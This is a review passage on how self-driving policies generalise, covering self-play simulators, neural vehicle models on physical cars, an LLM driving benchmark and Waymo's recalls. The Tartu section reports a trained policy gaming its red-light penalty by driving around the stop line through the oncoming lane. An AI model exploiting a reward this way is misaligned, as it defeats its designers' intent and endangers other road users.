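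Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan, it got the reactive score of 93.8 mentioned earlier. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), the policy scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. On Waymax, a simulator built from Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.16%, while the recorded human drives scored at most 99.07%. However, the GIGAFLOW team devised the Waymax score.

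These tests aren't equally strict. GIGAFLOW's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's towns, so the CARLA routes mainly test the policy with new traffic and vehicle physics. nuPlan and Waymax use real streets that the policy had never driven on, including some in Singapore. In all three tests, the policy received maps and object positions instead of camera images.

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan runs, and its developers attributed none of them to its driving. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor errors, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 runs, and the developers judged five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the developers' own judgements, but they published videos of the collisions.

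In a longer test in GIGAFLOW's own simulator, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The team compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 vehicle-kilometres in the United States. But copies of the policy controlled all the traffic, their reward weights made them cautious, and the simulator added less random error than in training. The result therefore shows that cautious copies of one policy rarely hit one another, which is much easier to achieve than safe driving among people.

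The varied training also left out slippery roads. GIGAFLOW's vehicles can always use up to 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, twice what the icy road in the earlier example allows. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, they can therefore travel at about 14 m/s, while the limit on that icy road is 9.9 m/s.

### The number of maps

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of training maps matters. They took roads, starting positions and destinations from nine-second Waymo recordings, then had self-play policies drive. Each map covers the surroundings of one recording, an area far smaller than a CARLA town.

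Their score is the share of runs in which the car reaches its destination in time without hitting anything or leaving the road. The table shows results without human driving data.

| Training maps | Score | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 68.8% |
| 100 | 0.598 | 40.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 13.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 9.2% |

Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 1,000 removed about four-fifths of the failures, and increasing it to 50,000 removed less than a third of those that remained. Variety helped a great deal at first, but adding more maps of the same kind eventually helped little.

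### A little human data

Self-play can also teach habits that work only among copies of the same policy. If every car in the simulation squeezes through narrow gaps at high speed, each one can learn to expect it of the others. To discourage such habits, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small imitation policy τ on human recordings. They then trained the self-play policy π to minimise

L_PPO + λ × KL(τ‖π)

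where L_PPO is the usual reinforcement learning loss, KL measures how far π's action probabilities are from τ's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison uses situations that π itself reaches, so the penalty also applies when the car has strayed from the human drivers' paths.

The table shows tests among recorded human traffic, which doesn't respond to the tested car. SMART is an imitation policy with extra closed-loop training.

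| Policy | Human driving data | Score | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.654 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds but barely changed the score, partly because the car left the road more often. The clearest change was in driving style. The average run lengthened from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds because the policy no longer rushed to its destination. It also kept larger gaps and gave way more often. Scores in this table aren't directly comparable with those in the map experiment's table. This table reports the best policies, and its score without human data is 0.967, well above the 0.908 in the map experiment.

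Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies only against recorded traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with recorded traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the policy drove the other cars. Self-play policies with the human-data penalty showed the opposite pattern, so each kind of policy caused fewer collisions in the kind of traffic it had trained with. Neither test included people who could react.

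*SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human driving, but uses a large model instead of the small imitation policy. It warns that a policy that only maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

### TerraZero's scripted hazards

GIGAFLOW relied on random traffic to create difficult situations. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) also script some of these situations in *TerraZero*. Their simulator takes road layouts from real maps and adds parked cars, crashed vehicles, road works and pedestrians who step into the road. It raises or lowers each vehicle's steering, throttle, acceleration limit and top speed by up to half.

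A TerraZero policy with about 3.5 million weights scored 94.19 in reactive traffic on Val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW. On interPlan's rare situations it scored 70.87, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed and 63.66 for SPDM, a version of PDM that considers more candidate paths. This is a large improvement for a policy that drives without a hand-written planner. However, Wu and colleagues say that interPlan's situations resemble the hazards they scripted for training, so the test measures how well the policy handles familiar kinds of hazards more than how it responds to surprises. They also chose the policy's reward and vehicle settings separately for each benchmark, but kept its weights the same.

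Wu and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training five policies on different sets of maps and testing each on Waymo's recordings and the four nuPlan cities. A policy trained on only five synthetic CARLA towns had an average safety score of 0.722. The other four, some trained on maps from hundreds of thousands of recordings, scored up to 0.740. A policy trained only in American cities did about as well in Singapore as one whose training included Singapore.

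The number of different situations probably matters more than the number of map files, which would explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that 10 maps are far too few. A whole town contains many junctions, and TerraZero starts cars at random places in it, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues took each car's start and destination from a recording. Wu and colleagues credit their randomisation, but they didn't train policies without it for this comparison. Each result also rests on only about 100 scenarios.

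The success in Singapore is less surprising given that the policy receives the direction of every lane as an input, so it can drive on the left by following the lanes. The camera-based planner that Naeinian and colleagues moved from Boston to Singapore had to infer the correct side of the road from images.

### DriveZero's reactive traffic

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, uses recorded scenes to provide variety. Its policy, DriveRL, was trained in simulated environments built from 922,703 nuPlan scenes. DriveRL normally controlled only one car, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements or followed a version of the car-following rule IDM.

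DriveRL scored 95.16 in non-reactive traffic and 94.25 in reactive traffic on Val14. On the difficult Test14-hard runs it scored 89.97 and 89.18, compared with 65.08 and 75.19 for PDM-Closed. Letting the policy also drive some of the other cars in training made little difference to its nuPlan scores. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark, where the reactive cars follow IDM, as they do in training. A policy trained among IDM cars has already encountered the driving behaviour it will face in this test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would cope with unfamiliar behaviour.

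### From exact positions to camera images

All these policies receive exact positions instead of camera images. Rendering realistic images for billions of training steps would take far more computing, so designers usually train in two stages. A teacher policy first learns to drive from exact positions, and a student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using images.

In DriveZero, each recorded moment comes with camera images and a list of object positions. The teacher, DriveRL, uses the positions to plan a path, and the student learns to predict that path from four cameras, so it never has to copy the human driver. Giving the teacher different destinations can produce several correct paths from one recording.

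On NAVSIM, the student scored 94.8, one point below its teacher and equal to the recorded human drivers. Training on another 237,000 simulated scenes raised the student's score to 95.3. This doesn't mean that it drives better than people, because it came out ahead by making more progress and avoided at-fault collisions slightly less reliably than the human drivers (99.2 against 100 on that component). The student also learned to choose between paths by predicting the components of the NAVSIM score.

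The student trains only on recorded positions, so the theory of compounding error suggests it should have trouble once it drifts from them. Another system, Gigapixel, uses DAgger during self-play, with the teacher as the expert. *DriveZero* compares the student with Gigapixel on a harder version of NAVSIM, whose second stage moves the car away from its recorded position.

| Policy | Recorded positions | Disturbed positions | Combined score |
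|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL (exact positions) | 84.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Gigapixel | 77.8 | 63.5 | 50.1 |
| DriveZero | 84.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero with simulated scenes | 82.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |

DriveZero did better than Gigapixel from the recorded positions and worse from the disturbed ones, as the theory would predict. The two systems differ in other ways too, so DAgger may not fully explain the difference. Adding simulated scenes raised DriveZero's score in disturbed positions by 8.3 points and lowered its score in recorded ones by 1.8 points.

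On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with images reconstructed from real recordings, the student trained with the extra scenes scored 46.6 without training in that simulator. This was the best score in the comparison, but it shows that driving from images in unfamiliar scenes remains much harder.

### Failures on the streets of Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues reported an attempt to apply GIGAFLOW's approach to a car they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two small networks on a map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Unlike in GIGAFLOW, they hid the randomised physical properties from the policy. Each vehicle had a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, and its steering and acceleration were up to 10% stronger or weaker than commanded. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered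 too much or too little.

Even with it, the policies scored only 17 to 30 on the three sets of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99. The policies had about a tenth as many weights as GIGAFLOW and no training on CARLA's streets. They also had far less practice, with 630 simulated years of driving for one network and 57 for the other, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. The experiment can't show which of these differences caused the lower scores, but the team's inspection of individual failures is informative.

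In training, a car lost reward if it crossed a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the junction. The team believes GIGAFLOW used a similar reward and can't explain why GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights.

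The policies also learned to avoid collisions without learning who has priority. Sisask and colleagues built 63 situations in which a car on a main road met another coming from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed who gave way in only one of the 63. Copies of the policy can apparently settle who goes first by reacting to each other's movements, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

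At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of tests, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. The policy was rewarded for avoiding collisions but not for giving way to pedestrians.

When the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle in CARLA while another was approaching, its car and the approaching one sometimes both braked and neither made room, leaving them stuck. The team concludes that its policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others, which is a predictable weakness of training a policy only with copies of itself.

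### The cost of breadth

The table compares the computing time for the reinforcement learning stage. The processors aren't equally fast, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

| Policy | Graphics processors | Training time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 8 A100 | under 10 days | under 1,920 |
| DriveRL | 96 | about 21 hours | about 2,000 |
| Sisask and colleagues | 1 B200 | 8–10 days | 192–240 |
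| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 consumer model | 15 hours | 15 |

The computing for GIGAFLOW cost less than $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices, or less than about $8,000 for the whole run. An open self-play recipe now takes less than a day of training on eight H100 processors. TerraZero used 16 A100 processors, but Wu and colleagues don't give the training time.

Simulators have also become faster, but the usual measure, steps per second, can be misleading because steps differ in length. Wu and colleagues report 2.8 million steps a second for TerraZero on eight processors and list GIGAFLOW at 530,000, its speed before it began discarding routine steps. GIGAFLOW's final speed was about 1.2 million. Each of its steps covers 0.3 seconds of driving, compared with 0.1 for TerraZero, so in an hour GIGAFLOW simulates about 42 years of driving and TerraZero about 32.

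NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a model that drives from camera images, takes a different approach, using 80,000 hours of recorded driving data. GIGAFLOW simulates that many hours of driving in about 13 minutes, but recorded data contain real streets, weather and people, none of which appear in an object-level simulator. Training a perception system or a camera-based student for a self-play policy brings back much of the need for real images. DriveZero's image network, for example, was trained for 800,000 steps with 2,048 images each, or about 1.6 billion images counting repeats.

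Some of the work has also moved from collecting drives to engineering. GIGAFLOW's developers trained many policies, watched videos of their rare collisions and fixed the simulator faults that had caused some of them. They also had to allow for false gaps in the road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, because most of the remaining cases of leaving the road were such errors. Wu and colleagues had to program the behaviour of each scripted road user, and their method can't use regions without detailed lane maps.

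Rewards also take work to tune. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in GIGAFLOW's reward, and TerraZero's has 23 adjustable parameters. Cornelisse and colleagues showed that half an hour of human driving can replace some of that tuning, using a reward that covers only destinations, collisions and leaving the road. None of these teams reports how many hours its engineers spent, so the published figures show that computing has become cheap but not that the total cost has fallen. In Tartu, more computing won't necessarily solve the problem at side roads, because the team hasn't yet found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way.

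## Experiments on physical vehicles

The designer of a simulator sets the road's grip, but on a real road grip changes with temperature, tyre pressure, tread wear and the surface, and an ordinary car has no sensor that measures it directly. Most experiments on physical vehicles therefore test only how well a controller can predict the vehicle's motion after the road or the tyres have changed.

### Neural and physics models of a car

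Engineers usually predict a car's motion with a physics formula such as the single-track model, which needs a few measurements, including the tyres' grip. Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019) describes a neural network that Nathan Spielberg and colleagues trained to predict the motion instead. They used 200,000 trajectories calculated from physics, along with recordings from a dry racetrack in California and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle, and published the work that year in *Science Robotics*.

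The network's inputs didn't include how slippery the road was, but they did include the car's recent motion, which contains information about friction. Suppose a car at 15 m/s turns its wheels far enough to produce 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration on a dry road, but over the next few tenths of a second the acceleration reaches only 2 m/s². A network trained on both dry roads and ice can learn that this response means ice. In gentle driving, however, a car responds in much the same way on both surfaces, so its recent motion contains little information about friction until the tyres are close to slipping.

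The physical test used an oval course on the dry racetrack. Popular Science's *Before self-driving cars can get safer, they need to push their limits* reports that the researchers set the path and the speed, about 46 mph on the straights and 25 mph in the bends, and the neural network controlled only the steering. The network drove a Volkswagen GTI about as well as a physics-based controller did, or slightly better. Over ten trials in an Audi, the physics-based controller also had lap times similar to those of a skilled amateur driver.

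The 2019 comparison on both surfaces was run in simulation. The network outperformed the physics-based model on each surface, especially when the two were mixed. Spielberg (2022), in *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, explains that the physics-based model did worst on the combined data because it had to use one average set of parameters. If it averaged friction coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, it would calculate a maximum speed of 15.7 m/s for the 50-metre bend, which is much too fast on ice and slower than necessary on a dry road.

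Later work made a fairer comparison by tuning the physics model for each test track, as an engineer who knew the surface would. It used model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly predicts the results of possible commands, chooses the best sequence, carries out its first command and then plans again. Spielberg's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling* (2021), reports that a neural model performed at least as well as the tuned physics model. In a further test on ice, with higher speeds and more varied friction, the neural controller stayed within 20 centimetres.

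The thesis also reports that the neural model predicts with complete certainty even where it has no training data. Spielberg therefore trained a network to estimate the model's uncertainty, so that the controller could avoid manoeuvres whose results the model couldn't predict. All these measurements come from the group that developed the controllers.

### A scale truck on grass and dirt

In *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains*, Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026) tested a neural model on more surfaces, using a single one-fifth-scale truck. Their network, OptCar, has about 300,000 weights, which stay fixed while the truck drives. It adapts without further training by compressing the last five seconds of motion and commands into 64 numbers, which it uses to adjust its predictions for 600 possible command sequences over the next second.

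For comparison, the team used a single-track physics model with parameters fitted to recordings from road, grass or dirt. The table gives the average distance in centimetres from a figure-of-eight path.

| Condition | Physics, 2 m/s | OptCar, 2 m/s | Physics, 6 m/s | OptCar, 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1.1 | 1.6 | 56.2 | 10.6 |
| Wet grass on a slope | 1.2 | 1.2 | 135.6 | 62.5 |
| Vegetation and dirt | 6.1 | 5.9 | 82.4 | 34.8 |
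| Pulling a cart | 12.9 | 1.1 | 101.2 | 22.9 |

At 2 m/s the physics model was about as good as the network, except with the cart. At 6 m/s, where the tyres slip much more, the network's error was less than half the physics model's in every condition. The network seemed to be at a disadvantage on dirt, because its final training didn't include that surface, while the physics model's parameters came from data collected on dirt. Neither model had data from driving with the cart.

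Each figure comes from three 15-second runs. Both controllers had trouble holding the highest commanded speed, 6 m/s. The truck's speed differed from it by an average of about 0.9 to 1.0 m/s with OptCar and 1.1 to 1.9 m/s with the physics model.

A second version of OptCar shows that a history of motion isn't enough by itself. It had the same design but learned from 30 minutes of real driving on road alone, while the main version learned from about five minutes on each of four surfaces. At 6 m/s, the road-only version's error was 9.3 centimetres on the road and 114.9 on wet grass. Its motion history contained evidence that the ground was slippery, but its real training data had no examples linking that evidence to how this truck moves on grass.

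Rana and colleagues also used the fitted physics formulas to help train the better network, by generating extra examples of fast, slipping manoeuvres, which are hard to record safely. These examples reduced OptCar's error at 6 m/s by 17% to 46%.

### Full-size cars with different tyres

Several experiments on full-size cars use drifting because the rear tyres are already sliding, so a small error in the vehicle model can make the car spin. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a test on a nearly unmodified Lexus LC 500. The controller used a neural vehicle model and updated it during the drive. It could still adapt after the researchers changed the tyres. Earlier controllers based on physics models hadn't been able to complete the drifting tests in this car.

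Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Drift Them All*, used one learned model for both a Toyota Supra and a Lexus LC 500, with different tyres and varying road conditions. Their network uses recent measurements to generate likely parameters for a partly physical vehicle model, rather than predicting the motion directly, and the controller plans with that vehicle model. It matched models trained for one specific task and outperformed them in unfamiliar conditions. This is good evidence that a single model can cover two quite different cars, though the developers made the measurements themselves and the tests involved drifting on a closed course without traffic.

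In these tests, the network supplies a model and a separate calculation chooses the commands. *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead tested a neural policy, which was trained in a simulator that had itself learned from recorded driving. The policy then drifted a real Supra and a real LC 500 without further training. The reported tracking error, "as low as" 10 centimetres, is a best case rather than the typical error.

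There is less evidence about worn tyres and winter roads. *Application of Neural Networks to External Parameter Estimation for Nonlinear Vehicle Models* reports that a network can estimate tyre stiffness and maximum grip across different tread depths, tyre types and surfaces. However, the network was used to estimate a car's motion on a racetrack, not to drive the car. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) tests an adaptive controller on patches of ice, wet road and standing water, with friction from 0.3 to 0.8, but only in simulation.

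### Correcting a formula during the drive

A controller can also keep its physics formula and learn only the formula's errors. Li, Huang and Li (2026), in *SPLIT*, predict the next state of the car as

next state = f(x, u) + g(z)

where f is a single-track model, x the present state and u the command. The correction g affects only the car's speeds and its rate of turning. Its input z contains just three numbers: the slip angles of the front and rear wheels and the driving torque. Mass and wheelbase hardly change during a drive, so the team measured them beforehand and left the correction to deal with the tyres. With so few inputs, a short drive can cover much of the range, and each update takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

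The team tested SPLIT on one full-size electric chassis on a uniform cement surface. In a double lane change at 14 m/s, the car hit cones when it used the formula alone. After SPLIT learned from less than ten seconds of that run, the car completed the manoeuvre without touching a cone. On a 579-metre track, the lap time fell from 60.1 seconds with the formula alone to 55.7 seconds on the tenth lap with SPLIT.

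Repeating a manoeuvre is a limited test of generalisation, so Li and colleagues also used less than a minute of data from the racetrack in two new manoeuvres: a sharper swerve at 10 m/s, and emergency braking combined with steering. The car completed both with the correction but neither with the formula alone.

Where SPLIT has no data, its correction returns to zero and the controller relies on the physics formula. This is more predictable than a neural model's confident prediction, but not necessarily safe. The formula's tyre parameters don't describe ice, so a car that suddenly reached an icy patch would need a large correction before it had collected any data there.

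### Learning from reward on a small car

SPLIT can learn even when the car is driving well, because it compares each predicted movement with the actual one. Learning from reward is harder, since the car has to find out which actions lead to better driving. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from reward on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a line of tape on the floor.

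The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It first learned to imitate human drivers. During the test drives, a second network called the critic predicts the total future reward, which depends on the car's distance from the line, its direction and how smoothly it steers. After each step, the computer calculates

δ = r + γv′ − v

where r is the reward just received, v and v′ are the critic's predictions before and after the step, and γ is 0.99. If v = 10, r = 0.1 and v′ = 9, for example, δ is −0.99, so the step went worse than expected.

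The computer also keeps a trace e for each weight θ in the policy, which records how changing that weight would have affected the probability of recent actions. It updates both at every step:

e ← γλe + ∇ log π(a)

θ ← θ + ηδe

Here ∇ log π(a) measures how the weight affects the log probability of the latest action a, λ is 0.95, and the step size η is one millionth. When δ is negative, the update makes recent actions less likely. Contributions to the trace halve about every 11 steps, or roughly a tenth of a second on this car, so the update mostly changes the probabilities of very recent actions.

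About 100 seconds into the drive, the team shifted the steering by 0.1 radians (nearly 6 degrees), which was 19% of the steering range. In one of three tests, they also let sunlight disturb the camera. The table gives the total reward per lap.

| Change | Last lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 | 47% |
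| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 | 27% |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 | 12% |

In every test, the car regained less than half of the reward it had lost, although Lemmel and colleagues describe the later rewards as comparable to the original ones. A person watched the car and steered it back whenever it strayed far from the line. The results also don't include a car with the same steering fault and fixed weights, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

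The integral term of a PID controller could probably correct this fault, since the test system already estimated the car's distance from the line to calculate the reward. With an integral gain of 0.1 radians per metre-second, an error of half a metre lasting two seconds would produce the full 0.1-radian correction. Learning from reward should be more useful for faults that adding a constant can't cancel, but this experiment didn't test such a fault on the physical car.

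Learning by error is hard to accept on a public road because the car has to drive badly before it can improve. In the first test, the lap after the change was by far the worst, and on a real street other people would be exposed to that driving. The policy also picks its actions partly at random while it learns. Even without a steering fault, most of the policies got worse at first because the critic started with random weights. Rechecking safety after each update, a problem raised earlier, becomes much harder when the policy's weights change at every step.

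### From one truck to another

A policy moved to another vehicle must handle different physics and often different sensor positions. The self-driving truck company Waabi (2026) reported in June that its software, trained to drive a Peterbilt 579, could also drive a Volvo VNL Autonomous. The Volvo has different sensors and controls, but Waabi used no new recordings, simulation data or fine-tuning. According to the company, the truck drove on highways and complex city streets without human intervention "since the very first mile".

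If the result holds up, it would remove much of the cost of supporting a new vehicle. But Waabi did the measuring itself and doesn't give the number of trucks, the distance or the weather. The distance matters because a truck that needs an intervention every 33 miles on average would still drive 100 miles without one about 5% of the time. Both vehicles are also heavy highway tractors, so the change is smaller than moving from a truck to a car.

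### comma.ai's learned simulator

The company comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that customers use in their own cars while they watch the road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains its policies to recover from small errors without practising on real roads.

Their earlier simulator took a recorded camera image, estimated the distance to everything in it and redrew the scene from a slightly different position. This worked only for small movements, usually under 4 metres, and other cars couldn't react. Redrawing also left visible flaws that depended on how far the simulated car had moved from its recorded position. The policy could learn to steer by those flaws, another misleading cue.

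The newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. It also predicts the path that the policy should learn to follow. A world model trained only on ordinary human driving has the same trouble recovering as an imitation policy, so Goff and colleagues also give it images from later in the recording. If the simulated car moves half a metre to the left, the world model has to generate a drive back to the known later position. The path it predicts shows the policy how to get back, replacing the labels that a human expert provides in DAgger.

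comma.ai released a policy trained this way in openpilot 0.10. The company reports "great performance in the real world" but gives no number of cars, crash rate or rate of driver corrections. Customers' cars cover a wider range of roads and weather than any test track, but a driver who corrects the steering can also prevent a failure from becoming visible.

### A general-purpose model in a Toyota

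comma.ai's equipment also features in a test of AI models that nobody designed specifically for driving. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, in *DrivingBench*, connected general-purpose models to the steering, accelerator and brakes of one Toyota Corolla. Each model drove through a fixed course of cones, one command at a time, with a person ready to brake. It had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could use what had happened in earlier attempts.

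| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The percentages show how much of the course each model completed while staying within 4 metres of the centre line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, driving 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds at a cost of $7.74. Its weights didn't change between attempts, so any learning came from the chat. Some of the improvement could be luck, because each model had only one series of attempts.

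Ramabadran and colleagues ran the test themselves, using one car on one course. GPT-6 Astra drove at an average of about 0.4 m/s, roughly a third of walking pace, so it had far more time for each decision than it would in traffic.

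## The record of driverless cars on public roads

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the largest record of driving without a human at the wheel. Its robotaxis had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, while most of the experiments on physical vehicles lasted minutes or hours. But Waymo chooses and maps the streets, has staff who can assist the cars remotely, and limits service in bad weather, so its results reflect these measures as well as the learned policy.

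### Widening the operating conditions

Operators of driverless cars start with a narrow operational design domain (ODD), then collect data in new conditions and test the car there before widening the ODD, so they rarely rely on zero-shot generalisation. In December 2022, Waymo's approved area in California was San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of northern and southern California in November 2025.

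Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the same process for snow. The company first collected data from tens of thousands of miles of driving in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and used it to train its networks to tell snow, slush and ice from ordinary road. It then tested the system on public roads, on closed courses where the car could lose traction on ice, and in simulation, which included a rare snowfall in New Orleans. Finally, Waymo opens the service with rules about the local conditions in which cars may operate.

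When a Waymo car detects low traction, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking, which makes its policy adaptive. It also shares what it senses with the other Waymo cars in the city. This could help in the earlier example of the icy bend, where a car has to brake well in advance. A car relying only on its own tyres may detect the ice too late, but another car may already have detected it. Waymo doesn't say how often its system mistakes ice for wet road, or how much snow would stop the service.

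In October 2025, Waymo named Detroit, Denver and Washington as snowy cities where its operations were growing, though that can mean testing without public rides. In July 2026, it announced driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*). Denver's public service is therefore only now entering its first winter, and it is too early to judge how well the preparation worked.

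### The system around the policy

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes several protections against unfamiliar conditions. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Radar can track other vehicles when heavy rain or fog obscures the cameras' view. The cars also use a detailed map, which helps when they can't see the road well. Waymo has replaced many small networks with fewer, larger ones, but it doesn't let a single network turn images directly into steering.

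A separate system on board Waymo's cars checks each planned path and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. It resembles the hand-written collision check in Mosaic, the nuPlan planner, but also uses AI. Another system, the Critic, searches millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving. The simulations are closed-loop, so the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

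These protections make it harder for outsiders to learn about the policy. When a car drives well in fog, the reason may be the radar, the map or the learned policy. When it drives into road works, the network may have failed to detect the cones, or it may have detected them and responded badly. In either case, the separate check may also have failed.

### Fewer injury crashes

Waymo says that its robotaxis are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It also says that they greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo made these comparisons and chose the human benchmark, but outsiders can check much of the crash count because US rules require companies to report many automated-vehicle crashes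 to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

This is strong evidence that the service is safe in the conditions where it runs, but much weaker evidence about other conditions, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. If it stops the cars before a storm, the storm adds no crashes to their record but may add some to the record of human drivers. Even comparing the cars with human drivers on exactly the same streets wouldn't show how the cars would do on streets they never use.

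An average can also hide trouble within the record. Suppose that 99% of the miles are in familiar conditions, where the cars have 2% of the human rate of serious crashes, and 1% are in changed conditions, where they have three times the human rate. If the human rate is the same in both, the overall ratio is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 3 ≈ 0.05

which is again 95% fewer serious crashes. These proportions are invented, but the published average can't rule them out.

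Waymo has kept a low crash rate while expanding into new cities, which is some evidence about how driverless cars handle unfamiliar places. But the crash rate is a test of Waymo's whole process of mapping, data collection and cautious opening. The experiments with recorded drives moved a policy from Boston to Singapore without any of those steps.

### A flooded road

Waymo's recalls show more closely what happens when conditions change. Because Waymo owns all the cars, a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on operations. Its filings describe each defect but often give little detail about which part of the system failed.

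On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

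The car apparently identified the danger, so the fault lay in the decision to continue. In the Fail2Drive simulations, the networks also sometimes detected an obstacle blocking the road and kept driving towards it. Waymo doesn't say whether a learned policy or a hand-written rule made its car's decision. Its immediate remedy was to narrow the ODD, which changed neither.

### Freeway construction zones

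Waymo began public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Road works soon led to incidents, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first ones.

In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

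The Phoenix cars didn't recognise the closure signs, which points to a fault in perception. Operations probably contributed too, because the closures were planned and someone could have given the cars the information in advance. The cause in the Bay Area is less clear, because Waymo says the system put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in the policy's priorities and the second a fault in perception, and Waymo didn't state in the filing how many cars had each problem.

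Waymo's remedy included new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also improved its tracking of planned road works and made more remote assistance available. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

The problem continued after the fix. According to Rivers, Waymo cars had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day after three cars entered an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

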